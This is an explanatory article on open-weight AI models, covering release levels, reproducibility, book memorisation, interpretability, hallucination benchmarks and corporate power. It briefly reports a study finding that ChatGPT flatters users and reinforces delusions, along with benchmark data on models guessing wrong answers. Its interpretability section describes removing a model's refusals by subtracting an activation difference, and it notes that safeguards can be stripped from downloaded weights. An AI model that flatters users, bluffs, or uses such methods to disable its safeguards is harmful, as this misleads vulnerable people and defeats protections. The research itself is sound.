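# Open-weight AI models in the dispute between critics of unreliable AI and advocates focused on catastrophic risk

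## What open weights are and who disagrees about them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download because its developer has published its weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they determine its output. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and everyone else uses the models through an app or a programming interface (API).

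Researchers, companies and governments have argued about publishing weights since at least 2019. Much of the argument is between people who worry about AI for different reasons. Critics who think AI is unreliable and oversold tend to welcome open weights, which let outsiders test companies' claims. Some people who fear a catastrophe want limits on release, because developers cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

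### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the sequence again. The architecture is the arrangement of these operations, and the weights are the values they use. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Further training on examples of good answers and on grades for the model's own answers produces an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. The weights store these refusals along with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can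 change the weights can change what the model refuses.

A person who downloads a model can do three things that a customer of a closed model can do only in part or not at all. The simplest is to run it privately. The Open Source Initiative points out in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that users can run such a model on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, or choose among outside companies to host it. Their prompts need never reach the developer, and the model does not change or disappear when the developer retires a product. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights of its own model, Ergo, because customers want this control.

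They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital could adapt a model to its own records this way without sending those records to anyone. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but on their own servers and under their own rules.

The third use of open weights is study, for which they give researchers more than an API does. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include one or more language models, along with steps that alter the request or the answer. A researcher who gets an odd answer cannot tell which part produced it. The paper defines an open-weight model as one for which researchers have the complete weights, a full description of the architecture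 and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input.

In practice, a model's size limits who can run it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says on the Kimi blog that its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, judges K3 impractical to run locally in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, and contrasts it with IBM's Granite models, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer and which companies can run on their own premises. Anyone can download the largest models, but running them takes a server cluster or the money to rent one, which many companies, universities, governments and criminals have.

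### The range of release

Developers have more choices than open and closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum that starts with models nobody outside the company can use. Four of the more open levels matter most to the dispute.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers to the requests they send | Most Claude and GPT models |
| Access for vetted outsiders | Whatever the developer agrees to give chosen people or organisations | Anthropic's Mythos |
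| Open weights | The weights and the means to run them | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
| Fully open | The weights, the training code, and the training data or a full account of them | Ai2's Olmo |

Vetted access fits the ladder a little awkwardly because it reaches fewer people than a public API. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, declined to offer Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability, but let selected organisations use it to secure their software. Vetted access can still rank higher than a public API when a developer lets a trusted tester examine the model's weights and internal workings, which researchers call white-box access. Many testers get only black-box access, which means they see the same outputs a customer would.

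The distinction between open-weight and fully open models causes the most confusion, because companies and newspapers often call both "open source". Publishing the weights releases the result of training but not the process that produced it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, argues that weights alone do not let a user fully study a model or verify why it gave a certain output. It cites an experiment in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, then used saved copies from successive stages of training to track how the model memorised or forgot that information. The researchers could not have done this with only the final weights.

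Few models go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla does point to a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code together. Lambert notes in *Open Language Models* (2026) that Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models. Usage of the terms also varies. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for releases that include the complete training data, while the Open Source Initiative accepts a detailed account of the data.

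Some developers attach conditions to the weights they publish. Moonshot released K3 under a more restrictive licence than its earlier K2, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model. But a licence doesn't stop people who ignore it, and RedMonk says it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a company can open a closed model later, but no one can close a model once it is open. This is the main argument for staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as evidence of its safety accumulates.

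### Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates

Reliability critics worry mainly that AI fails often, that companies oversell it and that people trust it too much. Prominent examples are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote a book about AI products that do not do what their sellers promise. Reliability critics tend to favour releasing model weights because outsiders can then check a model without the seller's cooperation. Many also think release could reduce a few large companies' control over the technology.

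Kapoor helped lead a study with Stanford researchers, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It credits open weights with allowing more customisation and deeper inspection, but accepts that no one can monitor or moderate what people then do with them. A joint Princeton and Stanford review found very little evidence that openly released language models could help bad actors more than closed models or tools without AI (Princeton Engineering, 2024). The models available then were much weaker than those of 2026, so the finding cannot settle the question for current models.

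Catastrophic-risk advocates worry mainly about mass harm from AI, either because people misuse it, for instance to build a biological weapon or attack power grids, or because people lose control of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is one of the best known. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some people with this worry favour limits on release because a closed model's protections depend on the developer controlling access to it. Anthropic screens requests to Claude for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts, but it could do neither with a copy running on someone else's computer. Amodei also has a commercial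 interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and open-weight ones compete with it on price.

These labels describe emphases, and many people hold both worries. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. In 2023 Seger had led more cautious work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which concluded that open release had mostly done good so far, but that the risks of releasing some highly capable models expected soon might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes that work among the arguments against opening models. A person can consistently think that secrecy concentrates power and that a few models are too dangerous to release.

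People who fear catastrophe also disagree about policy. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that users could remove the safeguards against hacking and bioweapons, but concludes that the United States should build more open-weight models, with better protections, rather than leave the field to China.

There is little dispute about what releasing a model's weights does, only about whether it is wise. Kapoor and colleagues identified five properties that distinguish downloadable models, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adopts in its analysis of how to manage the risks. Access is broader, customisation is easier, people can run and adapt the model locally, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate use. Reliability critics emphasise the access and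 the freedom to adapt, while catastrophic-risk advocates emphasise the developer's loss of control. A developer who publishes weights cannot choose only some of these properties, so the two sides disagree about how large the gains and dangers are for a particular model at a particular time.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

For years, publishing weights was ordinary practice. RedMonk traces it to AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing risks including spam and offensive output, but released it nine months later. As AI products began to make significant money, more developers kept their weights private. But Meta released the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and at Christmas 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model good enough to alarm investors. About a month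 later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value.

Open weights became the subject of a public fight in July 2026. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, offered it through its app and API, and promised the weights by July 27. Moonshot said K3 trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but outperformed the other models in its tests. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the announcement rattled investors. Within a week, the White House had floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft replied with an open letter defending open weights, to which Anthropic later responded. The fight began before the weights were available. Moonshot published them on July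 27, according to Chang (2026) in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

Neither worry about AI fully explains the dispute. The threatened ban was specifically on Chinese models, and American officials were accusing Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. RedMonk calls those accusations unsubstantiated. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. The US government did not go through with a ban, but the argument continued into the autumn, with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Amodei as the best-known people on opposite sides.

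Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, after removing hacking material from the training data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Amazon's Ergo followed on December 1 and became the strongest open-weight model from the United States. Most other leading open-weight models, including GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek's models, are Chinese.

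The strongest models overall remain closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 led in early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier, and Ergo about six. Results on individual tests vary a good deal. In Amazon's comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public programming test. Opus 5.5 won by 85.3 to 58.6 on software tasks that Amazon keeps private, which no developer could have trained for.

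## What outsiders can check when they have the weights

Anyone with an account can question a closed model and publish the answers. Someone who has the weights can also repeat a test on an unchanged copy, calculate how probable a particular answer was, examine the model's intermediate computations, train the model further to see what changes, and publish the results without relying on the developer for access. Much of the reliability critics' case for open weights rests on these checks. The checks vary in value because critics can already answer some of their main questions with ordinary access and can't answer others even with the weights.

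### Repeating a test on the same model

Other people can repeat an experiment on a model only if the model stays the same, and companies keep adjusting the models on their servers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One task was to identify whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), and half of them were. GPT-4 classified 84.0% correctly in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

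GPT-4's apparent decline in mathematics between March and June seems to reflect a change in how it answered. Chen and colleagues had told the models to reason step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four, enough for a bare "No". The June version called 99.7% of the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time, because half the numbers on the list were composite. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6%. So about 24 of the 33 lost percentage points came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning. A company whose software relied on that instruction would still have seen much worse results.

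Some variation between two runs is chance, because the software picks words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked a single version the same questions twice, and reported disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The change between versions was far larger, with 67.6% of GPT-4's answers on a second arithmetic task differing between March and June.

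The researchers could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered both through its API under separate dates. Dated versions partly make up for not having the weights, but the company decides how long to keep them available, and people who use a chat app may not know which version they have. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 over 29 days and asked it each day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model usually answered January 2026. On six days in September it answered the end of August 2026, and its writing also differed on those days, which suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name. The model's ratings of presidential actions stayed almost the same, so the change had little effect on the study, but a user could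 have noticed it only by asking the model about itself.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how much ChatGPT flatters users and reinforces delusions, and found that results from the API changed dramatically between mid-August and early October.

A downloaded file does not change in this way. A researcher can record which file, software and settings produced a result, and someone else can rerun the test years later. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can alter how a model runs. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measured how often this happens. The firm tested six open-weight models on hardware it controlled, using the developers' official weights and recommended precision, and then gave the same tests to 103 copies offered by hosting companies. The tests covered scientific reasoning, using software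 tools and recalling facts from long documents.

Of the 103 copies, 24 scored below the reference by more than chance would explain. Some hosts cut off long answers, and others handled requests to outside tools badly. One copy of GLM-5.3 stopped after 16,384 tokens (words or fragments of words), often before the model had finished reasoning, and scored 7.6% on the science test, compared with 63.6% for the reference copy. All 22 copies of a DeepSeek model matched their reference. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on Claude or GPT because they have no copy to use as a reference.

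### Measuring the probabilities behind an answer

A chatbot's reply is one random sample from a large set of possible replies. A person with the weights can use the model to compute the probability of any text, without waiting for the model to produce it.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined a factual dispute central to many copyright lawsuits. Authors say language models store copies of their books, while AI companies say the models store only statistical patterns. The researchers studied 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3. This collection of nearly 200,000 books had circulated on file-sharing networks, and several developers had used it for training. Half the books in the study were a random sample. The rest included popular and obscure titles, and works by authors who were suing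 Meta.

They took a passage of 100 tokens from each book, moved ten characters forward, took another, and continued to the end. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The first 50 tokens of a passage served as the prompt, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given everything before it, and so on. Because these probabilities multiply, P would be only about 0.5% even if every correct token had a 90% chance. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised when P reached 0.1%, which requires an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87% per token.

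To show that a model could not reach 0.1% just by writing plausible prose, they also tried the method on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even a ten-trillionth of one percent. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied text, such as verses from the King James Bible.

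Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, with some striking exceptions. The table gives the share of a book's text that falls inside a passage with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, P at least 1% | The same book, P at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, P at least 1% |
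|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had also memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers gave it the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. But across random passages from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6%. Even if Meta had truthfully published that average, Orwell's publisher could not have used it to find out whether the model had memorised *1984*.

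People have also extracted training text from closed products, but a survey of this kind would be impractical through a chat window. A passage with a probability of 0.1% turns up about once in a thousand attempts, so testing all 27,000 passages of *The Great Gatsby* by repeated sampling would take about 27 million requests. With the weights, each passage needs only one run of the model. All the experiments together took 394 GPU-days, or about two weeks on 28 AI chips, which a university can afford.

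If the weights contain a copy of a book, a court could treat the model itself as an infringing copy and order its destruction. A developer that publishes such weights is also distributing the copy. Cooper and colleagues do not think their results clearly favour either side. The results weaken the companies' claim that models do not store books, but they also make it harder for authors to sue as a single class, because a model may have memorised one author's book and hardly any of another's.

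### Examining and changing the model

As a model answers a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Someone running the model can record and change them. To study refusals, for example, a researcher can record the activations for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, calculate the average difference between the two sets, and subtract it from the activations while the model is answering. If the model then stops refusing, the difference helped to produce the refusals. Finding the difference alone would not show this, because activations can vary with refusal without causing it.

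This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, name it as a field that depends on access to a model's internals. It matters for reliability because a model's explanation of its own answer is just more output, and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends less treatment for patients of one ethnic group. A tester could discover this through an API by changing the ethnicity given in a patient's notes and comparing the answers. With the weights, the tester could also look for activations that track ethnicity when the notes never mention it, and check whether changing those activations alters the recommendation.

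But activations are much harder to read than ordinary software. A researcher usually has to guess what to look for, and may find a pattern that explains only some of the behaviour. Findings about one model may also not hold for another, so results from open models may not apply to the strongest models, which are closed. Their developers run these experiments themselves, but outsiders cannot repeat them unless they are granted white-box access.

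Researchers can also use fine-tuning as an experiment, testing a model before and after training it on chosen examples. If a short round of training brings back a behaviour that the developer had tried to remove, the earlier training had suppressed the behaviour without eliminating it. The same method helps show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but does not use it. If researchers had had the weights of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, they could have trained it to write out its reasoning again and checked whether its accuracy on prime numbers recovered.

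Some developers release a model's weights from both before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, which lets researchers measure what that training changed. Basdevant and colleagues add that access to the finished version helps researchers evaluate how robust a developer's safety training is. Customers who pay to fine-tune a closed model can run some of these experiments in limited form, within the developer's rules.

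### Publishing without the developer's permission

Researchers can usually report what a company's chatbot wrote without the company's approval, but they need an account, which the company can close, and the model has to remain available long enough for others to check the result. A researcher who has downloaded the weights doesn't need an account or depend on the company to keep the model available.

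The book study's sample included works by people who were suing Meta when the research began, and the study found that a Meta model could reproduce entire books by other authors. The researchers published their code and the results for each book. Meta could dispute the findings, but it could not take the model away from the researchers or prevent another group from repeating the work. OpenAI could do both with a model available only through its API.

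Still, critics of closed models often publish unflattering results. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did so using an ordinary API, and commercial testing firms do the same. Having the weights matters most when a study takes a long time, needs an exact copy of the model, or threatens the developer's legal position.

### What outsiders can measure without weights

Perhaps the most familiar complaint about language models is that they make things up. Outsiders can test this using only a model's answers. Artificial Analysis does so with AA-Omniscience, which contains 3,000 factual questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions are not multiple-choice, and a model can decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate", better described as a guessing rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those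 it declined.

The figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting.

| Closed model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
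| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong. A high guessing rate does less harm when a model knows most of the answers, but it makes the remaining errors harder for a user to spot.

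The results also show that models that know more don't necessarily guess less. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it had the highest guessing rate in the table. Guessing rates also don't fall steadily as companies release new models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), using an earlier version of the test, recorded a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

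Developers also publish their own figures, which can look very different. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra initially gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% within hours. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used different tests, so 2% and 51% do not contradict each other. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure would not have known how much the result depended on the test.

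Output tests can also examine more sensitive behaviour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared chatbots from several companies in conversations about mental health, covering 30 combinations of a user's vulnerability and goal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behaviour, and xAI's Grok 4 the most. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same family, except among the Grok models. These models are now old, but the method would work equally well on current ones, open or closed.

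A reliability critic can document a lot without the weights. The main weakness of such tests is that they depend on the developer's continued cooperation. When Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 4 Carbon in October, Google was offering it only to selected users, so most researchers could not have repeated the test.

### The training data

Some reliability critics think open weights reveal far too little. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* (August 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to a *New York Times* article that called a new open-weight model from Meta open-source. Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities, argues that open-source software is valuable because people can see how it works and change any part of it. He thinks people can do little of this with open-weight models, because the developer withholds the raw data, how it prepared that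 data, and the exact algorithms and settings it used.

Marcus gives examples of what outsiders cannot do with the weights alone. A developer cannot find out whether a model would be safer if its training had left out everything from Reddit, or use a large company's training process on different data. A regulator cannot search the training data for bias, or for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon. According to Marcus, scientists cannot find out how much of a model's output repeats its training data and how much goes beyond it, which Marcus considers arguably the central question in AI. They also cannot check whether the answers to their tests were in the data.

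James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes a similar case in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Landay regards open weights as progress because people can run the models privately, but calls the practice "open distribution". Without the training data, Landay argues, researchers cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. They can only observe the finished system from the outside and guess why it behaves as it does. Landay wants developers to meet the highest level of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough account of it.

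The book study shows that both of them overstate their case slightly. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of particular books a model could repeat, which is part of what Marcus says scientists cannot do. They also found evidence about training data that the developers of DeepSeek V1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 did not disclose. The developers had not said whether they used Books3, but the models reproduced passages unique to some of the books with high probability. The researchers concluded that the developers had very likely trained the models on at least parts of those books. This evidence came from probabilities inside the models, so "from the outside" is not quite accurate either.

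However, the researchers could only test for books whose text they already had, and no method would have let them list everything a model had trained on. They also relied on disclosures about training data to check that their method worked, namely that the Llama models had trained on Books3 and that Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books. If every developer had kept its data secret, it would have been harder to tell memorisation from coincidence.

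Weights can provide strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but they can rarely show that it was absent. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3, which included *Sandman Slim*, but the model could reproduce less than half a percent of the book. Marcus is also right about the broader question, because exact repetition is only the simplest way for a model to depend on its data. A model that paraphrases a source or copies the structure of an argument would pass a test for exact repetition, and finding that source would require a search of the data.

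The same problem affects tests of ability. If a model has trained on a test's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Testers have responded by keeping questions secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of model performance so that 60% of it came from private tests or tests with unpublished answers. On the revised index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight developers may have trained more heavily on public tests. But the firm also changed the tasks, and the newer ones may be harder for open-weight models. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Either one could also explain Amazon's comparison, in which the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a public test but lost to it on a private one.

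Private tests also require the public to trust the tester, since nobody else can inspect the questions. Open weights help a little because a tester can run the model on a private computer, so the questions never reach the developer. Every test of a closed model sends the questions to the company that made it.

Marcus's point about customisation is harder to dispute. Fine-tuning can add knowledge or discourage a behaviour, but it cannot reproduce the model that different training data would have produced. Basdevant and colleagues likewise note that there seems to be no simple way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. This matters when the information turns out to be false or someone withdraws consent for its use.

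### What fully open models add

A fully open model makes some of the experiments on Marcus's list possible. Basdevant and colleagues describe two early examples. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a set of 16 models, each with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. EleutherAI also published tools for reconstructing the exact order of the models' training data. In February 2024, Ai2 released the first Olmo models with more than 500 checkpoints, the full datasets, the training and testing code, and the training logs.

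If the training data is available, researchers can check whether it contained a test question by searching the text for exact matches, then for close paraphrases. They can also measure how often different groups of people appear in the data and compare this with how the model describes them, the kind of audit Landay wants. If the model makes a strange error, they can look for documents that might have caused it.

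The checkpoints also record how the model changed during training. The experiment that tracked how Olmo memorised and forgot new information depended on them, and it could establish cause because the researchers controlled what the model saw. Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984*, but without the model's checkpoints and training data they couldn't tell when that happened or how many copies of the text it took.

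With the training code, outsiders can run the most demanding test: changing the data and training the model again. They could leave out Reddit, for example, and see whether the new model was safer. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, and Basdevant and colleagues warn that the cost of computing limits what openness achieves in practice. The first Olmo models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Researchers can retrain a small model many times, but their findings may not hold for a much larger one. Landay proposes that universities build and study leading systems themselves.

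Developers also have reasons to keep data private. Some of it may contain personal information, and Marcus suspects copyright is part of the explanation, since publishing the data would show authors what a company had used. That may be why so few large models are fully open. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open alongside Olmo, but this is debatable because its published data has gaps.

### Failures in hospitals and offices

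A researcher with the weights, the data and the code would still not know how often a model's mistakes harm patients. Hospitals and offices use products that combine a model with parts such as hidden instructions, filters, a search tool and a screen where staff read the answers. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish the model from this larger system and argue that safety depends heavily on the setting in which people use it.

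The parts of a product other than the weights can change its behaviour a good deal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that what OpenAI presented as the same or nearly the same model behaved very differently in the ChatGPT app and through the API. OpenAI had added a router that moved sensitive conversations to other models, and the researchers could not test it at scale. Outsiders with the weights of any one of those models could not have worked out from them what a distressed user saw in the app.

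Ordinary software faults can matter just as much. When Artificial Analysis tested five hosted copies of Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, two of them sent certain text entries, such as booking IDs, to other programs as numbers. Those two scored about 50% on the tool-use test, compared with 59.1% for the reference copy, but did about as well as it on the other tests. An office using one of them might have blamed the model for failed bookings that the host's software had caused.

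In a hospital, the result also depends on which records the system receives and on whether a doctor has time to check its answer. An evaluator needs logs of real use and a record of what happened to the patients to find out how often the system fails. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep complete logs and doesn't have to ask the developer for them. But the hospital then decides whether outsiders may see them.

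## Whether open weights reduce the power of the largest AI companies

Many reliability critics also hope that open weights will reduce a few large companies' control over AI, but some of those companies' best-known critics doubt it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does not redistribute power, because a few companies own the computing power needed to train and run models. Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, restated the argument in *Open Source*, an interview published in February 2026.

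According to Whittaker, AI companies are borrowing the reputation of open-source software. Whittaker thinks open-source software arguably did spread power, since its licences let anyone reuse and change a program. But AI also takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, which people don't get by downloading a model. Whittaker accepts that open models are useful, for instance to a company that has to keep its data on its own premises, but does not accept that they threaten the largest companies' scale, reach or ability to set technical standards.

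Open weights affect some kinds of corporate power more than others. A company can control chips and data centres, training data, models, the distribution of AI to users, or decisions about who may use a model and for what. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model and of most decisions about its use. Publishing weights does much less to reduce control over chips, data and distribution, and may even help some of the companies that already dominate them.

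### Chips and data centres

Kimi K3 costs nothing to download, but the hardware to run it is expensive. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of precision. To run at a useful speed, they have to fit in the fast memory of specialised AI chips, called accelerators. A high-end accelerator might have 192 gigabytes:

- At 4 bits: 1,400 ÷ 192 = 7.3, so 8 accelerators.
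- At 8 bits: 2,800 ÷ 192 = 14.6, so 15 accelerators.

The real model is slightly bigger than this because Moonshot published K3 in a 4-bit format that adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, puts the total at about 1.56 terabytes. That takes nine accelerators, one more than a standard server holds, and a working service also needs memory for the text its users send. According to Nvidia, K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which makes it cheaper to run, but all the weights have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Thunder Compute concludes that most teams can use K3 only through a hosting company, and the arithmetic supports this, though the company has an interest in saying so.

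A small model, by contrast, can fit in a laptop's ordinary memory, since seven billion weights at 4 bits each take up 3.5 gigabytes. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, describe how the programmer Georgi Gerganov took advantage of this in March 2023 to create llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on personal computers. The computer has to read the weights from memory again for each token, which is usually the main limit on speed. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can run a 3.5-gigabyte model at about 28 tokens a second at most, which is faster than most people read.

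Some language models can run on a laptop, contrary to Whittaker's claim that they are too large for users' devices, but a 3.5-gigabyte model would be hard to run on many of the phones that Signal supports. Smaller models are also weaker. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the top score on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that could run on a single accelerator scored 23 points below it.

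People who want a stronger model therefore have to buy or rent data-centre hardware. Open weights give them a choice of hosting company, but most of those companies buy their chips from Nvidia. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI accelerators. So Nvidia, which led the July 2026 letter defending open weights, usually gains whichever hosting company a customer chooses.

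On personal computers, Nvidia has more competition. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp's code and found substantial work to support chips from Apple, Intel and Huawei, which sell few or no AI chips to the big cloud companies. But Nvidia has influence here too. One part of llama.cpp uses Vulkan, a standard meant to work with any manufacturer's graphics chips. Nvidia's engineers contributed little to that part before late 2024, but by 2026 they were making about half of the changes, including adding support for a feature found only on Nvidia hardware.

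### Training data and the next model

The missing training data that Marcus complains about also affects competition. Without it, companies can add their own data only by fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as lowering the cost of fine-tuning, so the more a developer discloses, the less another company has to spend to reach a given quality. This helps a company with valuable data, but the company still can't use the downloaded weights to train a competing model from scratch.

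Developers have also disclosed less about their training data as open weights have spread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed five years of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In 2025, models released without their training data overtook truly open-source ones in downloads for the first time.

The same study found that Google, Meta and OpenAI once dominated downloads of open models, but their share fell sharply as independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies gained. The study warns that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen could become the new dominant suppliers. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, were open-weight by August 2026, and seven of those eight were Chinese. American companies have lost some power in this part of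 the market, but a good deal of it has gone to a few companies in China.

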